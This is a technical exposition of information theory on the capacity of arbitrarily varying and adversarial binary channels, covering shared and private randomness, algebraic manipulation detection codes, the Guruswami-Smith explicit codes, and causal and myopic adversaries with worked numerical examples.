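Elimination leads to a dichotomy. Without shared randomness, the capacity of an arbitrarily varying channel is either zero or exactly the value with shared randomness. Together with the results of Ericson and of Csiszar and Narayan, this gives

- capacity 0 if the channel is symmetrizable
- capacity max_P min_Q I(P, W_Q) if it is not

On a symmetrizable channel such as the adder, the parties therefore need only about 2 log₂ n bits of shared randomness, but they cannot send them over the channel because the adversary can imitate the prefix that carries them, just as it imitates the message.

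A small change to the channel can remove the obstacle. Suppose the adder channel randomly drops one in a million of the 1s in the adversary's fake codeword. When it drops a 1 where the sender transmits 0, the receiver gets a 0, which rules out the fake codeword. The channel is no longer symmetrizable, so its capacity jumps from zero to 1/2. However, the codewords must be very long, because even the short prefix needs many millions of symbols to make such drops likely.

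### Average and maximal error

These results for deterministic codes, which assign one fixed codeword to each message, depend on how one measures failure. The average error is the probability of failure when all messages are equally likely. The maximal error is the probability of failure for the worst message. In both cases the adversary chooses the worst state sequence. A code with a small average error may fail every time for a few messages, and those messages may differ from one state sequence to another.

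For random noise, the distinction between average and maximal error hardly matters, because one can discard the worse half of the codewords and lose only one bit of message length. This does not work against an adversary, since the set of bad codewords changes with the state sequence. A deterministic code with small maximal error must work even if the adversary chooses the state sequence knowing the message, and therefore the codeword. When the adversary can flip a limited number of bits, this is exactly Hamming's worst-case problem.

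No general formula is known for the capacity of deterministic codes under maximal error. Ahlswede points out that such a formula would solve Shannon's zero-error problem, which asks for the highest rate on an ordinary noisy channel when the receiver must never make a mistake. That problem is still open in general.

Private randomness removes the difference between the two criteria. Ahlswede's proof again uses about n² codes, but shuffles the assignment of codewords to messages in each one. The sender picks a code at random and announces it in the prefix. A state sequence may still ruin some codewords, but a given message has a different codeword in each code, and only a few of these are ruined. So even an adversary who knows the message doesn't know which codeword to attack.

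With private randomness, the capacity under maximal error equals the capacity of deterministic codes under average error. Ahlswede calls this result "a gift from the gods" because in many systems the sender does not know how likely each message is, so an average over messages has little practical meaning. The result matters even more for security, since an adversary may know or choose the message.

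### A limit on the adversary's budget

So far the adversary could use any state without limit. With bit flips, the sender could then communicate nothing, because an adversary that flips each bit independently with probability 1/2 makes the received word completely random. We can limit the adversary by assigning a cost to each state and requiring the average cost per symbol to be at most Λ. If s = 1 has cost 1 and s = 0 has cost 0, Λ is the largest allowed fraction of ones in the state sequence.

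With shared randomness, the budget changes the capacity formula only by restricting the minimum to distributions Q whose expected cost is at most Λ.

Without shared randomness, the prefix no longer works. The adversary's budget covers the whole transmission, so it can concentrate its flips on the prefix. If it may flip 10 percent of a million bits, or 100,000, it can flip each of the prefix's 4,000 bits with probability 1/2. That takes about 2,000 flips and leaves about 98,000 for the message. *The Capacity Region of the Arbitrarily Varying MAC* (2019), which extends the theory to several senders sharing a channel, states more generally that a positive capacity under a budget does not guarantee reliable transmission over a fraction of the codeword.

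*The Capacity of the Arbitrarily Varying Channel Revisited* (Csiszar and Narayan, 1987) finds the capacity by a different method. It also shows that the dichotomy fails under a budget, because the capacity without shared randomness can then be positive but lower than the capacity with it.

The reason is that imitation now has a price, which depends on the codewords. For a given distribution P of the sender's symbols, one can compute the lowest average cost of any rule U that makes the channel symmetric. If this cost is above Λ, the adversary cannot afford the attack. The capacity is therefore

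C = max_P min_Q I(P, W_Q), taken only over those P that are too expensive to imitate

The sender may have to give up the distribution that carries the most information and use one that costs the adversary more to copy.

On the adder channel, the adversary can imitate the sender only by setting s = x′, where x′ is a fake codeword, so the share of ones in x′ must stay within the limit Λ. If Λ is below 1/2, the adversary cannot imitate codewords with equally many zeros and ones, and the lack of a shared secret does not reduce the capacity. If Λ is 0.8, the sender must use codewords in which slightly more than 80 percent of the symbols are ones. These carry less information, so the capacity falls to 0.350. The table gives the values for several choices of Λ.

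| Adversary's budget Λ | Capacity with shared randomness | Capacity without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.484 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.350 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.218 |
| 1 (no limit) | 0.5 | 0 |

The loss depends on the adversary's freedom to concentrate its budget in one part of the transmission. In *Sliding Window Adversarial Channels*, Dey, Jaggi and colleagues (2025) consider an adversary that must stay within its budget in every stretch of the transmission, where the stretch length grows faster than log n but more slowly than n. This adversary cannot overwhelm a short section, so the sender can use sieving without a shared secret, by transmitting the key and the tag in a short section after the list-decodable codeword.

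If the adversary's constraint prevents it from imitating some distribution of symbols, this method achieves the full capacity that shared randomness would allow. On the adder channel with Λ = 0.8, it raises the rate from 0.350 to 0.5. Only the short section needs codewords made up mostly of ones, so the sender can use equal proportions of zeros and ones for the rest.

### Oblivious bit flips

An oblivious adversary that may flip at most pn bits is a special case of this model, with y = x ⊕ s and a budget of p. The worst distribution of states within the budget flips each bit with probability p, so the capacity with shared randomness is 1 - H(p).

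Without shared randomness, one has to check whether the adversary can afford to imitate the sender. It can use a fake codeword as its flip pattern, which costs as many flips as the codeword has ones. Or it can use the complement of a fake codeword, which costs as many flips as the codeword has zeros. All other imitation rules are random mixtures of the two. If half of the sender's bits are ones, every imitation costs n/2 flips, and for p below 1/2 the adversary cannot afford any of them. Equal proportions are also what the sender needs to reach the highest rate, so the capacity is

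1 - H(p) for every p below 1/2

This capacity is the same as for random noise, and achieving it requires no shared secret. At p = 0.25, for example, it is 0.189, compared with zero in Hamming's model. For bit flips, hiding the codeword from the adversary is therefore enough to raise the capacity from its value in Hamming's model to its value in Shannon's.

A counting argument similar to Ahlswede's explains why deterministic codes can do this under average error. If the codewords are chosen at random, at a rate slightly below 1 - H(p), then any fixed pattern of pn flips has only an exponentially small chance of moving a given codeword too close to another one. The code has exponentially many codewords, so the chance that the pattern ruins as much as one percent of them is far smaller than 2^(-n). Since there are at most 2^n patterns, some code exists in which no pattern ruins more than one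 percent of the messages. The same argument works for any smaller percentage.

Such a code cannot be linear. Dey and colleagues note that a pattern that causes an error for one codeword of a deterministic linear code does so for all of them. The adversary therefore does not need to see the transmitted codeword, and the best possible rate is no higher than in Hamming's model. This is inconvenient because most practical codes are linear. Explicit codes for oblivious bit flips avoid the problem by using the sender's private randomness.

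The result also depends on the sender being able to use as many ones as zeros. Suppose sending a 1 takes energy, so the share of ones in a codeword may be at most w, where w is below 1/2. Dey, Jaggi and colleagues show in their work on sliding windows that the capacity without shared randomness is zero whenever w is at most p, because the adversary's error pattern can then be a copy of any codeword. With w = 0.2 and p = 0.25, for example, shared randomness would allow a rate of 0.123, but without it the sender cannot reliably transmit even one bit.

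## Oblivious errors and the sender's private randomness

Random codes can reach the rate 1 - H(p) against oblivious bit flips, but any given error pattern may make the receiver decode a few messages incorrectly, and an adversary who knows the message can exploit this. There is also no known way to decode a long random code in reasonable time. A sender with private random bits can avoid both problems without first agreeing on anything with the receiver.

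### Additive errors

The sender encodes the message m together with a string ω of fresh random bits into an n-bit codeword Enc(m, ω). The adversary chooses an error vector e, a string of n bits with at most pn ones, and the receiver gets Enc(m, ω) ⊕ e without knowing ω or e. A stochastic code corrects these additive errors with failure probability δ if, for every message m and every allowed e,

Pr[Dec(Enc(m, ω) ⊕ e) = m] ≥ 1 - δ

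where only ω is random. As Guruswami and Smith point out, a guarantee for every pair of m and e lets each depend on the other. The adversary may study the code, learn the message or even choose it, and then pick the worst e for that message. The one thing it may not use is ω. Independent flips and long bursts both fit the model, as long as they stay within the budget, because neither depends on the codeword.

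The term "oblivious channel" goes back to Langberg's *Oblivious channels* (2006), which appeared in a journal as *Oblivious Communication Channels and Their Capacity* (2008). In Langberg's model, the code is deterministic and the message is random. A channel assigns each codeword a probability distribution over error vectors, and a fully oblivious channel assigns the same distribution to all of them. Langberg also considered partly oblivious channels, calling a channel γ-oblivious if it uses at most 2^((1 - γ)n) different distributions. If γ is above (2 + H(p))/3, the capacity against all such channels is at least γ - H(p). At p = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 this guarantees a rate of 0.431, compared with 0.531 for γ = 1. So if the adversary's errors depend on n/10 bits of information about the codeword, the sender loses at most n/10 bits of message.

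If the encoder is deterministic and the adversary knows the message, hiding the codeword doesn't help, because each message has only one codeword and the adversary can compute it. The code must therefore meet the same distance requirement as in Hamming's model.

Linear codes must meet this requirement even if the message is random and hidden from the adversary. Langberg proves that if a linear code does not meet it, then whatever decoder the receiver uses, some error vector within the budget makes decoding fail for at least half of all messages.

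### Detecting changes without a key

List decoding leaves the receiver with several candidate messages. In sieving, the sender and receiver share a secret key, and a tag computed with that key identifies the right candidate. Without a shared key, the sender has to put its random bits into the codeword, where the adversary can alter them.

*Detection of Algebraic Manipulation with Applications to Robust Secret Sharing* (Cramer, Dodis and colleagues, 2008) studies a closely related problem, in which an adversary cannot read the contents of a storage device but can change them by adding a string of its choice. A message encrypted with a one-time pad is vulnerable to the same kind of change. The pad hides the message perfectly, but anyone who flips a bit of the encrypted text flips the same bit of the message, and the recipient cannot detect it. An algebraic manipulation detection (AMD) code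 is a randomized encoding that exposes such changes with high probability, without a key.

Their construction divides the message into d blocks x₁, ..., x_d of b bits each and treats every block as an element of the finite field with 2^b elements. The sender draws a random field element r, computes the tag

s = r^(d+2) + x₁r + x₂r² + ... + x_d r^d

and stores or sends the triple (x, r, s). The receiver recomputes the tag from x and r and rejects the triple if it does not match s.

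The sum is almost the same as in the tag for sieving. The term r^(d+2) is new, and it is there because the adversary can now change r as well as the message. Take d = 3 and leave the term out, so that s = x₁r + x₂r² + x₃r³. In this field, adding any element to itself gives 0. An adversary who knows the message picks some nonzero a and adds

- a to r
- x₃a² to x₁ and x₃a to x₂
- x₁a + x₂a² + x₃a³ to s

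The new tag is then correct for every r, and the message has changed if x₃ is not 0. In effect, the adversary has shifted the polynomial sideways and changed the coefficients to compensate. With r⁵ included, the shift also produces a term ar⁴. The message determines only the coefficients of r, r² and r³, so no change to it can cancel that term.

The general proof is short. Suppose the adversary changes x to x′, adds Δr to r and adds Δs to the tag, where x′ differs from x. The altered triple passes if

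(r + Δr)^(d+2) + Σ x′ᵢ(r + Δr)^i = r^(d+2) + Σ xᵢr^i + Δs

The highest power, r^(d+2), cancels. If Δr is not 0, the term (d + 2)Δr · r^(d+1) remains. Its coefficient is nonzero if d is odd, since adding an odd number of copies of Δr gives Δr. If Δr is 0, at least one power of r has the nonzero coefficient x′ᵢ - xᵢ. In both cases, the changes go unnoticed only if r is a root of a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d + 1, which has at most d + 1 roots. The adversary chose the changes without knowing r, so this happens with probability at most (d + 1)/2^b.

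The random element and the tag add 2b bits to the message. Cramer and colleagues prove that any AMD code with failure probability 2^(-κ) must add at least 2κ - 1 bits, and their construction comes close to this bound. It adds fewer than 300 bits to a one-megabyte message for a failure probability of 2^(-128). Earlier constructions added nearly two megabytes because they tied the failure probability to the length of the message.

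### Picking the message from the list

An AMD code only catches changes that do not depend on r. The adversary's flips satisfy this condition, but the receiver checks candidates from a list decoder. In general, these could differ from what was sent in ways that depend on the whole codeword, including r. Guruswami and Smith rule this out by using a linear code.

Let C be a linear code that is (p, L)-list decodable. The sender transmits

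E(m, r) = C(m, r, s)

where s is the AMD tag of m and r. The receiver lists all codewords of C within distance pn of the received word, converts each back into a triple, and accepts the one whose tag is correct.

Let c be the transmitted codeword and c′ a false one on the list. Because C is linear, v = c ⊕ c′ is also a codeword. The distance between the received word c ⊕ e and c′ is the number of ones in c ⊕ e ⊕ c′ = v ⊕ e, which is also the distance between v and e. This distance is at most pn because c′ is on the list, so v is one of at most L codewords within distance pn of e. These codewords depend only on e and the code.

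Each v corresponds to an offset, the amount by which a false triple differs from the true one. Once the adversary has chosen e, all the offsets are fixed, and r is independent of them. The AMD code therefore applies to every false candidate, and adding up the probabilities gives

failure probability ≤ L(d + 1)/2^b

The same bound covers candidates with the right message but the wrong r, so the receiver recovers the sender's random bits too.

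With d = 99, b = 40 and L = 100, the message has 99 × 40 = 3,960 bits. The tag and r add 40 bits each, so C encodes 4,040 bits. The failure probability is at most 100 × 100/2^40, about 9 in a billion, for every message and every error vector within the budget. The 80 extra bits multiply the rate by 99/101, a loss of about 2 percent.

Limiting the lists to 100 candidates also lowers the rate slightly. Silas (2026) proved in *The list size of random linear and LDPC codes at capacity* that when ε is small, a random linear code of rate 1 - H(p) - ε almost always has lists of at most about H(p)/ε candidates. For L = 100, ε is about H(p)/100, or 0.005 at p = 0.1. Together with the tag, this reduces the rate from 0.531 to about 0.516. The theorem describes the limit of long codewords, so the figure is approximate for a message this short.

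In the earlier sieving example with half a million message bits, the parties needed an 88-bit secret key. For the same lists and failure probability, b = 39 is enough here, so the sender adds 78 bits to the message and the parties share no key. However, the adversary must not see the codeword.

Larger values of d and L bring the rate as close to 1 - H(p) as desired. If d and L stay fixed while the message grows, b grows in proportion to n, and the failure probability shrinks exponentially. Csiszar and Narayan had already shown that codes with this performance exist, but with a much more complicated argument about random codes.

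C is linear, but the set of words that the sender may transmit is not, because the tag is not a linear function of m and r. If that set were linear, Langberg's result would apply to this code too, and some error vector would cause decoding to fail for half of all pairs of m and r.

If the adversary exceeds its budget of pn flips, the receiver almost always reports a failure instead of returning a wrong message. The true codeword is no longer on the list, but the offsets of the codewords on it are still independent of r, so each passes the check with probability at most (d + 1)/2^b.

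Researchers have since used AMD codes to filter the output of other list decoders. *Efficient Decoding of Twisted GRS Codes and Roth-Lempel Codes* (2025) mentions their use with generalized Reed-Solomon codes, which have large alphabets and fast list decoders. For binary codes near the optimal rate, the construction, like sieving, proves that good stochastic codes exist, but without an efficient list decoder the receiver needs an exponentially long search.

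### Hiding the key inside the codeword

To get a fast decoder, Guruswami and Smith (2009) returned to scrambling in *Explicit Capacity-achieving Codes for Worst-Case Additive Errors*. Scrambling works with codes that are easy to decode, but the receiver needs the key. A short prefix cannot carry the key, because the adversary would use some of its allowed errors to destroy it. Guruswami and Smith therefore spread the key over many small control blocks and hid these at random positions among the payload blocks, which carry the message.

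The sender proceeds as follows, where N is the length of the whole codeword and ε is a small constant that determines the gap to capacity:

1. Draw three random seeds of ε²N bits each. The first determines a permutation, the second an offset, and the third the positions of the control blocks.
2. Encode the message with an efficient code for random flips, permute the bits and add the offset. Cut the result into payload blocks whose length is proportional to log N.
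3. Use the three seeds as the coefficients of a polynomial f over a finite field with about N elements, and evaluate f at many points α₁, α₂, and so on. This is a Reed-Solomon code.
4. Encode each pair (αᵢ, f(αᵢ)) as a control block of the same length as a payload block, using fresh random bits.
5. Insert the control blocks among the payload blocks at the positions that the third seed determines.

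Seeds this short cannot specify a fully random permutation, so the sender uses one with limited independence, which Smith had shown to be enough for the payload code.

Each control block uses a small version of the code from the existence proof, with d = 1 and the tag r³ + xr. The control blocks fill only a small part of the codeword, so their rate hardly matters, and the sender can use an explicit low-rate code with a fast list decoder. This small code corrects an error fraction of p + ε, slightly more than the adversary's average. An ordinary code could not correct that fraction when p is 1/4 or more.

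### How the receiver finds the control blocks

The receiver does not know where the control blocks are, since their positions depend on a seed stored in those blocks, so it tries to decode every block as if it were a control block.

The adversary can ruin most, but not all, of the control blocks. To ruin a block, it must push the block's error fraction above p + ε. Because the average error fraction across all blocks is at most p, it can do this to at most a share p/(p + ε) of them. With p = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, this share is about 99 percent, so at least about 1 percent of the blocks survive. The adversary doesn't know which blocks are control blocks, so about the same share of those survives. The small code decodes nearly all of the surviving control blocks correctly. It can detect when a block has too many errors, so it reports a failure on nearly all of the ruined ones.

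The offset makes a payload block unlikely to look like a control block. Its bits are independent over stretches much longer than a block, so each payload block is a uniformly random string. It stays uniformly random after the adversary's flips because the adversary chose them without knowing the offset. The small code's rate is so low that only about 1/N² of all strings are close enough to a valid control block to pass as one. There are fewer than N payload blocks, so the expected number mistaken for control blocks is below one.

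The receiver now has a collection of pairs, most of which lie on the polynomial f. Each pair includes its evaluation point αᵢ, so the receiver doesn't need the many missing blocks or the numbering of the rest, which it could not have worked out. For every 30 coefficients of f, the proof guarantees at least 60 correct pairs, fewer than 10 false pairs from damaged control blocks, and fewer than 10 from payload blocks. Two different polynomials with 30 coefficients agree in at most 29 points, so a wrong polynomial can match at most 29 of the correct pairs and fewer than 20 false ones. The true polynomial matches at least 60, and a classical algorithm finds it quickly.

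The coefficients of f are the three seeds. The receiver uses them to discard the control blocks, remove the offset and undo the permutation. If the adversary has put all its flips into the payload, the error fraction there is slightly above p, so the sender chooses a payload code that can correct that fraction. The flips land at nearly random positions, as in ordinary scrambling.

Guruswami and Smith prove that for every p below 1/2 and every ε above 0, there are explicit stochastic codes of rate at least 1 - H(p) - ε that correct every additive error vector with at most pN ones. Encoding and decoding take polynomial time, and the parties share no secret. The failure probability is at most exp(-cN/log² N), where c depends on p and ε. This bound shrinks slightly more slowly than the one in the existence proof.

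These were the first efficient codes to reach this rate against worst-case additive errors. They also give efficient deterministic codes for a random message that the adversary does not know, since the sender can use part of the message in place of the random bits. The receiver must then recover all of these bits, including those in control blocks that the adversary has destroyed, so the simplest version changes the construction to use the same random string in every control block.

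The theorem is asymptotic, and the constants in its proof require enormous codewords. At p = 0.1, a control block needs at least 11.3 log₂ N bits, and there are 24εN/log₂ N of them, so they take up a share of about 271ε of the codeword. To keep this share to 1 percent, ε must be about 0.00004. The offset's seed has ε²N bits, and it must be at least as long as one block for every block to look uniformly random. This alone requires a codeword of more than 300 billion bits, or about 40 gigabytes. A more careful analysis would probably lower that number, but the construction was meant to prove that efficient codes exist, not to serve as a practical design.

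### When the channel can read the codeword

Both constructions depend on the adversary not knowing the sender's random bits, but they include those bits in the codeword, encoded with a public code. An adversary who reads the codeword can decode it as the receiver does.

Very little leakage is enough to remove the guarantee in the existence proof. *Leakage-resilient Algebraic Manipulation Detection Codes with Optimal Parameters* (Aggarwal, Kazana and Obremski, 2025) studies AMD codes against an adversary who learns part of the encoding before choosing the offset. It proves that if the adversary may learn any fraction ρ of the encoding, the code's rate κ must satisfy 2ρ + κ < 1. In the example with d = 99, κ is 99/101, so ρ must be below 1/101, which means fewer than 40 of the 4,040 bits may leak. If the 40 bits of r leak, an adversary who also knows the message can compute a valid tag for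 any other message.

Guruswami and Smith describe two ways the efficient construction breaks when the adversary can see the transmitted bits. The first is forgery. Seeing the bits tells the adversary which ones to flip to replace a payload block with a string of its choice, which an oblivious adversary cannot do. It can then draw its own three seeds, compute the corresponding polynomial and write valid control blocks over parts of the payload. Replacing a random-looking block means flipping about half its bits, so at p = 0.1 the adversary can overwrite about a fifth of all blocks. If the sender's control blocks take up only 1 percent of the codeword, the forged ones can greatly outnumber them. Even if every genuine control block arrives undamaged, the receiver cannot tell which set of seeds came from the sender.

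The second way is to find the genuine control blocks and attack them. If they take up 1 percent of the codeword, flipping half their bits changes only 0.5 percent of the codeword and leaves the receiver with no usable seeds. The adversary can instead leave the control blocks alone and use them to learn the permutation. It then knows where each payload bit belongs and can concentrate its errors where the payload code is weakest, as if the sender had not scrambled anything.

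Guruswami and Smith handle forgery by letting the receiver return a short list, and they protect the control blocks by limiting the adversary's computing power. Limiting how much of the codeword the adversary sees would not be enough for this construction, because the polynomial f has so much redundancy that an ε/8 share of the undamaged control blocks determines all its coefficients. With ε = 0.001, an adversary who reads about one block in 8,000, chosen at random, can recover all three seeds.

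## Adversaries that see part of the transmission

Guruswami and Smith's efficient code fails once the adversary reads a small sample of the codeword, but other codes withstand adversaries that see far more. A causal adversary sees each symbol as the sender transmits it, a delayed adversary sees it some steps later, and a myopic adversary sees a noisy version of the whole codeword in advance. Whether this information helps an adversary depends on what it can still do with it.

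### One symbol of delay

The effect of delay is clearest with erasures. Suppose the adversary may erase at most pn of the n bits.

| Adversary | What it has seen when it decides on bit i | Capacity | At p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | nothing | 1 - p | 0.7 |
| Delayed by one bit | bits 1 to i - 1 | 1 - p | 0.7 |
| Causal | bits 1 to i | 1 - 2p | 0.4 |
| Omniscient | all n bits | at most 1 - 2p | between 0.12 and 0.25 |

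The range in the last row comes from the Gilbert-Varshamov and linear-programming bounds. *The benefit of a 1-bit jump-start, and the necessity of stochastic encoding* (Dey, Jaggi and colleagues, 2018) proves the result for a delay of one bit. *A characterization of the capacity of online (causal) binary channels* (Chen, Jaggi and Langberg, 2014) presents codes that reach 1 - 2p against a causal adversary, matching an upper bound by Bassily and Smith. It also shows that letting the adversary look ahead by a small fraction of the codeword hardly changes the capacity.

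An example shows why seeing the current bit matters so much. Suppose a 450-bit message is encoded as a 1,000-bit codeword, a rate of 0.45, and the causal adversary can erase 300 bits. The adversary lets the first 400 bits pass, which leaves about 2^50 possible messages. It picks one of these at random and uses its codeword as a fake. Over the remaining 600 bits, the real and fake codewords differ in about 300 places, since two unrelated bits differ half the time. The adversary compares each bit with the fake one as it passes and erases it only if they differ. Its 300 erasures are just enough, and the received word fits both messages equally well.

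An adversary that is one bit behind must decide whether to erase each bit before seeing it. If it can't predict the bit, it doesn't know whether the real and fake codewords differ there, so it has to erase every bit to hide every difference. Its 300 erasures can then hide only the last 300 bits. The first 700 arrive intact, which is enough to identify the message at any rate below 0.7.

### Why the encoder must be random

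With a deterministic encoder, the adversary can usually predict the next bit. Dey and colleagues prove that deterministic codes cannot exceed a rate of 1 - 2p even if the adversary sees each bit one step late.

In this attack, the adversary waits until the number of messages that fit what it has seen is a small fraction of n. From then on, if all the remaining codewords have the same next bit, the adversary knows that bit in advance and erases it only if it differs from the fake. If the remaining codewords differ in the next bit, the adversary erases it. One step later it sees what the bit was, which rules out at least one codeword, so these extra erasures are also limited to a small fraction of n. The attack's success probability in the proof is tiny, but it does not shrink as codewords get longer, so the code is not reliable.

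Private randomness defeats this attack by keeping every bit uncertain until the sender transmits it, even if the adversary already knows the message. In the code of Dey and colleagues, each message has a random base codeword and its own random division of the n positions into groups. Each group has a small flip probability, and the sender flips each bit of the base codeword with its group's probability. For a codeword of about a million bits, there are five groups, with probabilities of 1/1024, 1/512, 1/256, 1/128 and 1/64. The sender flips about 6,300 bits, or 0.6 percent. This share goes to zero as n grows, so the flips barely reduce the rate.

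The receiver uses the early part of the codeword to narrow the messages down to a short list and the rest to choose among them. Suppose the adversary already knows the message and erases every later bit in which the real and fake base codewords differ. The surviving bits are the same in both base codewords, but many of them belong to different groups under the two messages. The receiver can count the flips among bits that would flip with probability 1/64 under the real message and 1/128 under the fake one, and see which message fits. The adversary sees each flip one bit too late to erase it. A causal adversary could erase the flips as they occurred, and they are so rare that this would use almost none of its budget.

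The effect of a one-symbol delay depends on how the adversary changes symbols. Dey and colleagues also compare channels in which each symbol can take more than n values. If the adversary adds something to a symbol, a one-symbol delay again raises the capacity from 1 - 2p to 1 - p. If it replaces the symbol with one of its own, it controls what the receiver gets without having to know what the sender transmitted, so the capacity rises only gradually with the delay. At p = 0.3, a delay of a tenth of the codeword raises the capacity from 0.4 to 0.5.

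### The push attack and the limit at one quarter

An oblivious bit-flipping adversary can imitate the sender only by adding a whole fake codeword, which takes about n/2 flips. An adversary that sees the current bit needs half as many, because it can flip bits only where the real and fake codewords differ, each with probability 1/2. Each received bit then comes from the real or the fake codeword with equal probability, so the receiver cannot tell which codeword is real, as on a symmetrizable channel. The two codewords differ in about n/2 positions, so this "push" towards the fake takes about n/4 flips.

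Guruswami and Smith use this attack to prove that unique decoding at any positive rate is impossible for p above 1/4, even if the channel has almost no memory. The proof has four steps:

1. The channel contains one stored word s, the encoding of a random message m′ with fresh random bits. For each transmitted bit cᵢ, it outputs either cᵢ or sᵢ, each with probability 1/2.
2. Exchanging c and s does not change the distribution of the output, so the decoder is right at most about half the time.
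3. As in the Plotkin bound, the expected distance between c and s is at most n/2, so the expected number of flips is at most n/4.
4. To stay within a strict limit of (1/4 + ν)n flips, the channel counts its flips and stops when it reaches the limit. By Markov's inequality, the distance is at most (1/2 + ν)n with probability at least ν, and in that case the channel almost never reaches the limit. The decoder then fails about half the time, so the overall failure probability is at least about ν/2.

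At p = 0.3, for example, ν is 0.05, and decoding fails at least 2.5 percent of the time, however long the codeword is. The channel needs only the current bit, coin flips and a counter of about log₂ n bits. The word s does not have to be random, because at least one fixed word causes decoding to fail at least as often as a random one does on average. Somebody who has studied the code can find such a word and build it into the channel.

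### Random errors before the push

Below p = 1/4, the adversary has too few bit flips to push through the whole codeword, so it saves most of them for the end. *Upper Bounds on the Capacity of Binary Channels with Causal Adversaries* (2012) introduced this attack for bit flips under the name "babble-and-push". In the babble phase, the adversary flips bits at random, so the receiver learns less from the early part of the codeword and many messages remain possible. The adversary knows which bits it flipped, so it can work out the same set of possible messages as the receiver. It picks one of them at random and pushes the rest of the transmission towards that message's codeword.

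Suppose it spends p̄n flips on babbling. The other (p - p̄)n are enough to push over the last 4(p - p̄)n positions, since a push flips a quarter of the bits. Babbling therefore covers a share α = 1 - 4(p - p̄) of the codeword, with an error fraction of p̄/α. By Shannon's theorem, the receiver can learn at most α(1 - H(p̄/α))n bits from this part, and the attack works if the message is longer than that. The adversary chooses the p̄ that makes this limit as low as possible. Chen and colleagues proved that codes exist at every rate below the limit, so the capacity against a causal adversary is

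C = min α(1 - H(p̄/α)), taken over all p̄ from 0 to p

for p up to 1/4, and zero from there on.

At p = 0.2 and n = 1,000, the adversary's best plan is to flip about 24 of the first 295 bits at random and push over the last 705. The real and fake codewords differ in about 353 of those 705 places, and the adversary flips half of them, about 176, which uses up the budget of 200 flips. The receiver can learn only about 176 bits of information from the first 295 bits, so the capacity is 0.176. A shorter babble phase would leave more messages possible, but the longer push would exceed the budget. *The Capacity of Online (Causal) q-ary Error-Erasure Channels* (2016) describes the same trade-off for larger alphabets and for adversaries that combine errors with erasures.

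The table compares the capacities for bit flips.

| Error fraction p | Random or oblivious flips | Causal adversary | Omniscient adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.53 to 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.527 | 0.28 to 0.46 |
| 0.15 | 0.390 | 0.352 | 0.12 to 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.278 | 0.176 | 0.03 to 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.189 | 0 | 0 |

For p up to about 0.080, the minimum in the formula is at p̄ = p, so the adversary does best by babbling until the end. The capacity is then exactly 1 - H(p), so seeing the current bit does not help the adversary. Above 0.080, the capacity falls linearly to zero at p = 1/4. With erasures, however, seeing the current bit lets the adversary reduce the capacity by p at every p below 1/2.

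Against bit flips, the capacity also returns to 1 - H(p) for every p below 1/2 if the adversary's view lags by a constant fraction of the codeword's length, however small. Chen and colleagues note that the same techniques work for much shorter delays that grow only as a power of log n.

### How the receiver counters a causal adversary

The code of Chen and colleagues divides the codeword into chunks. Each chunk encodes the whole message together with fresh random bits. The receiver chooses a cut-off point, list-decodes everything before it, and uses everything after it to pick the true message from the list.

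With erasures, the receiver can choose the cut-off by counting the missing bits. For example, with n = 1,000, p = 0.3 and a message of 350 bits, the adversary can erase 300 bits. If it erases nothing at first, the receiver needs slightly more than 350 bits to get a short list. Any two candidates then differ in about 325 of the remaining 650 places, which is more than the adversary can erase. If it erases 100 bits early on, the receiver has to wait for about 450, and the candidates differ in only about 275 of the remaining places, but the adversary has only 200 erasures left. Each early erasure uses up one of its 300 erasures and removes only half a difference on average.

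The fresh random bits make this reasoning valid. While attacking the early chunks, the adversary does not know what the later ones will look like, so it cannot ensure that the list contains a candidate that stays close to the real codeword until the end. Dey and colleagues left open whether deterministic codes could also reach 1 - 2p here.

With bit flips, the receiver cannot count the errors. It tries one cut-off after another, and a schedule fixed in advance sets the share of flips it assumes up to each one. If the assumption is wrong, no candidate fits the rest of the received word, and the receiver moves on to the next cut-off. Most of the proof shows that, whatever the adversary does, the actual share of flips must come close to the schedule at some point.

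*The Capacity of Causal Adversarial Channels* (Zhang, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) extended these results to any finite alphabet and to cost limits on both the sender and the adversary. It requires that the sent symbol and the adversary's state together determine the received symbol. Otherwise the adversary could not compute the receiver's list, and the paper's version of babble-and-push would fail. The capacity formula is harder to use than the one for bits because both sides may change their strategy from chunk to chunk, and the optimization runs over all these choices. Sarwate counts this among the result's drawbacks.

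These proofs use random codes, which have no known fast decoder. For causal erasures, Sarwate describes codes with polynomial-time decoding at rates close to 1 - 2p. The sender picks each chunk's code from a library of random linear codes, which takes a number of private random bits proportional to log n.

### Seeing the whole codeword through noise

A myopic adversary can study the whole codeword before it chooses any errors, but each bit it sees is wrong with probability q, independently of the others. It is omniscient when q = 0 and blind when q = 1/2. Dey, Jaggi and Langberg (2016), in *Sufficiently Myopic Adversaries are Blind*, found a threshold at q = p, above which the capacity is 1 - H(p), the same as against a blind adversary.

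The explanation is that such an adversary cannot work out which codeword the sender transmitted. A code with a rate just below 1 - H(p) has about 2^((1 - H(p))n) codewords. The true one lies at a distance of about qn from the adversary's noisy copy, and a random codeword does so with probability of about 2^(-(1 - H(q))n). The number of codewords that fit the adversary's view is therefore about

2^((H(q) - H(p))n)

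For p = 0.1, q = 0.15 and n = 1,000, this is about 2^141. The adversary must choose one error pattern without knowing which of these codewords was sent.

It remains to show that no single error pattern ruins more than a tiny share of these codewords. To simplify the proof, Dey and colleagues also reveal to the adversary a smaller set that contains the true codeword and still has 2^(δn) members for some small δ. For a fixed error pattern, only polynomially many codewords outside the set are close enough to any shifted member to cause confusion, and each can be confused with only polynomially many members. Outside codewords therefore ruin only polynomially many of the set's exponentially many members. A similar argument, applied to one part of the set at a time, limits confusion between members. The chance that a random code violates these limits for a given view and error pattern is about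 2^(-βn²) for some constant β. There are fewer than 2^(2n) combinations of view and pattern, so almost every code satisfies the limits for all of them.

The argument works only if there are many codewords, because at a rate below 1 - H(q), which is 0.390 in the example, the adversary could usually decode its noisy copy. A sender with a short message should therefore pad it with private random bits. This padding can also keep the message secret. If q is greater than p, the sender can transmit reliably at rates up to H(q) - H(p), which is 0.141 in the example, while the adversary learns almost nothing about the message.

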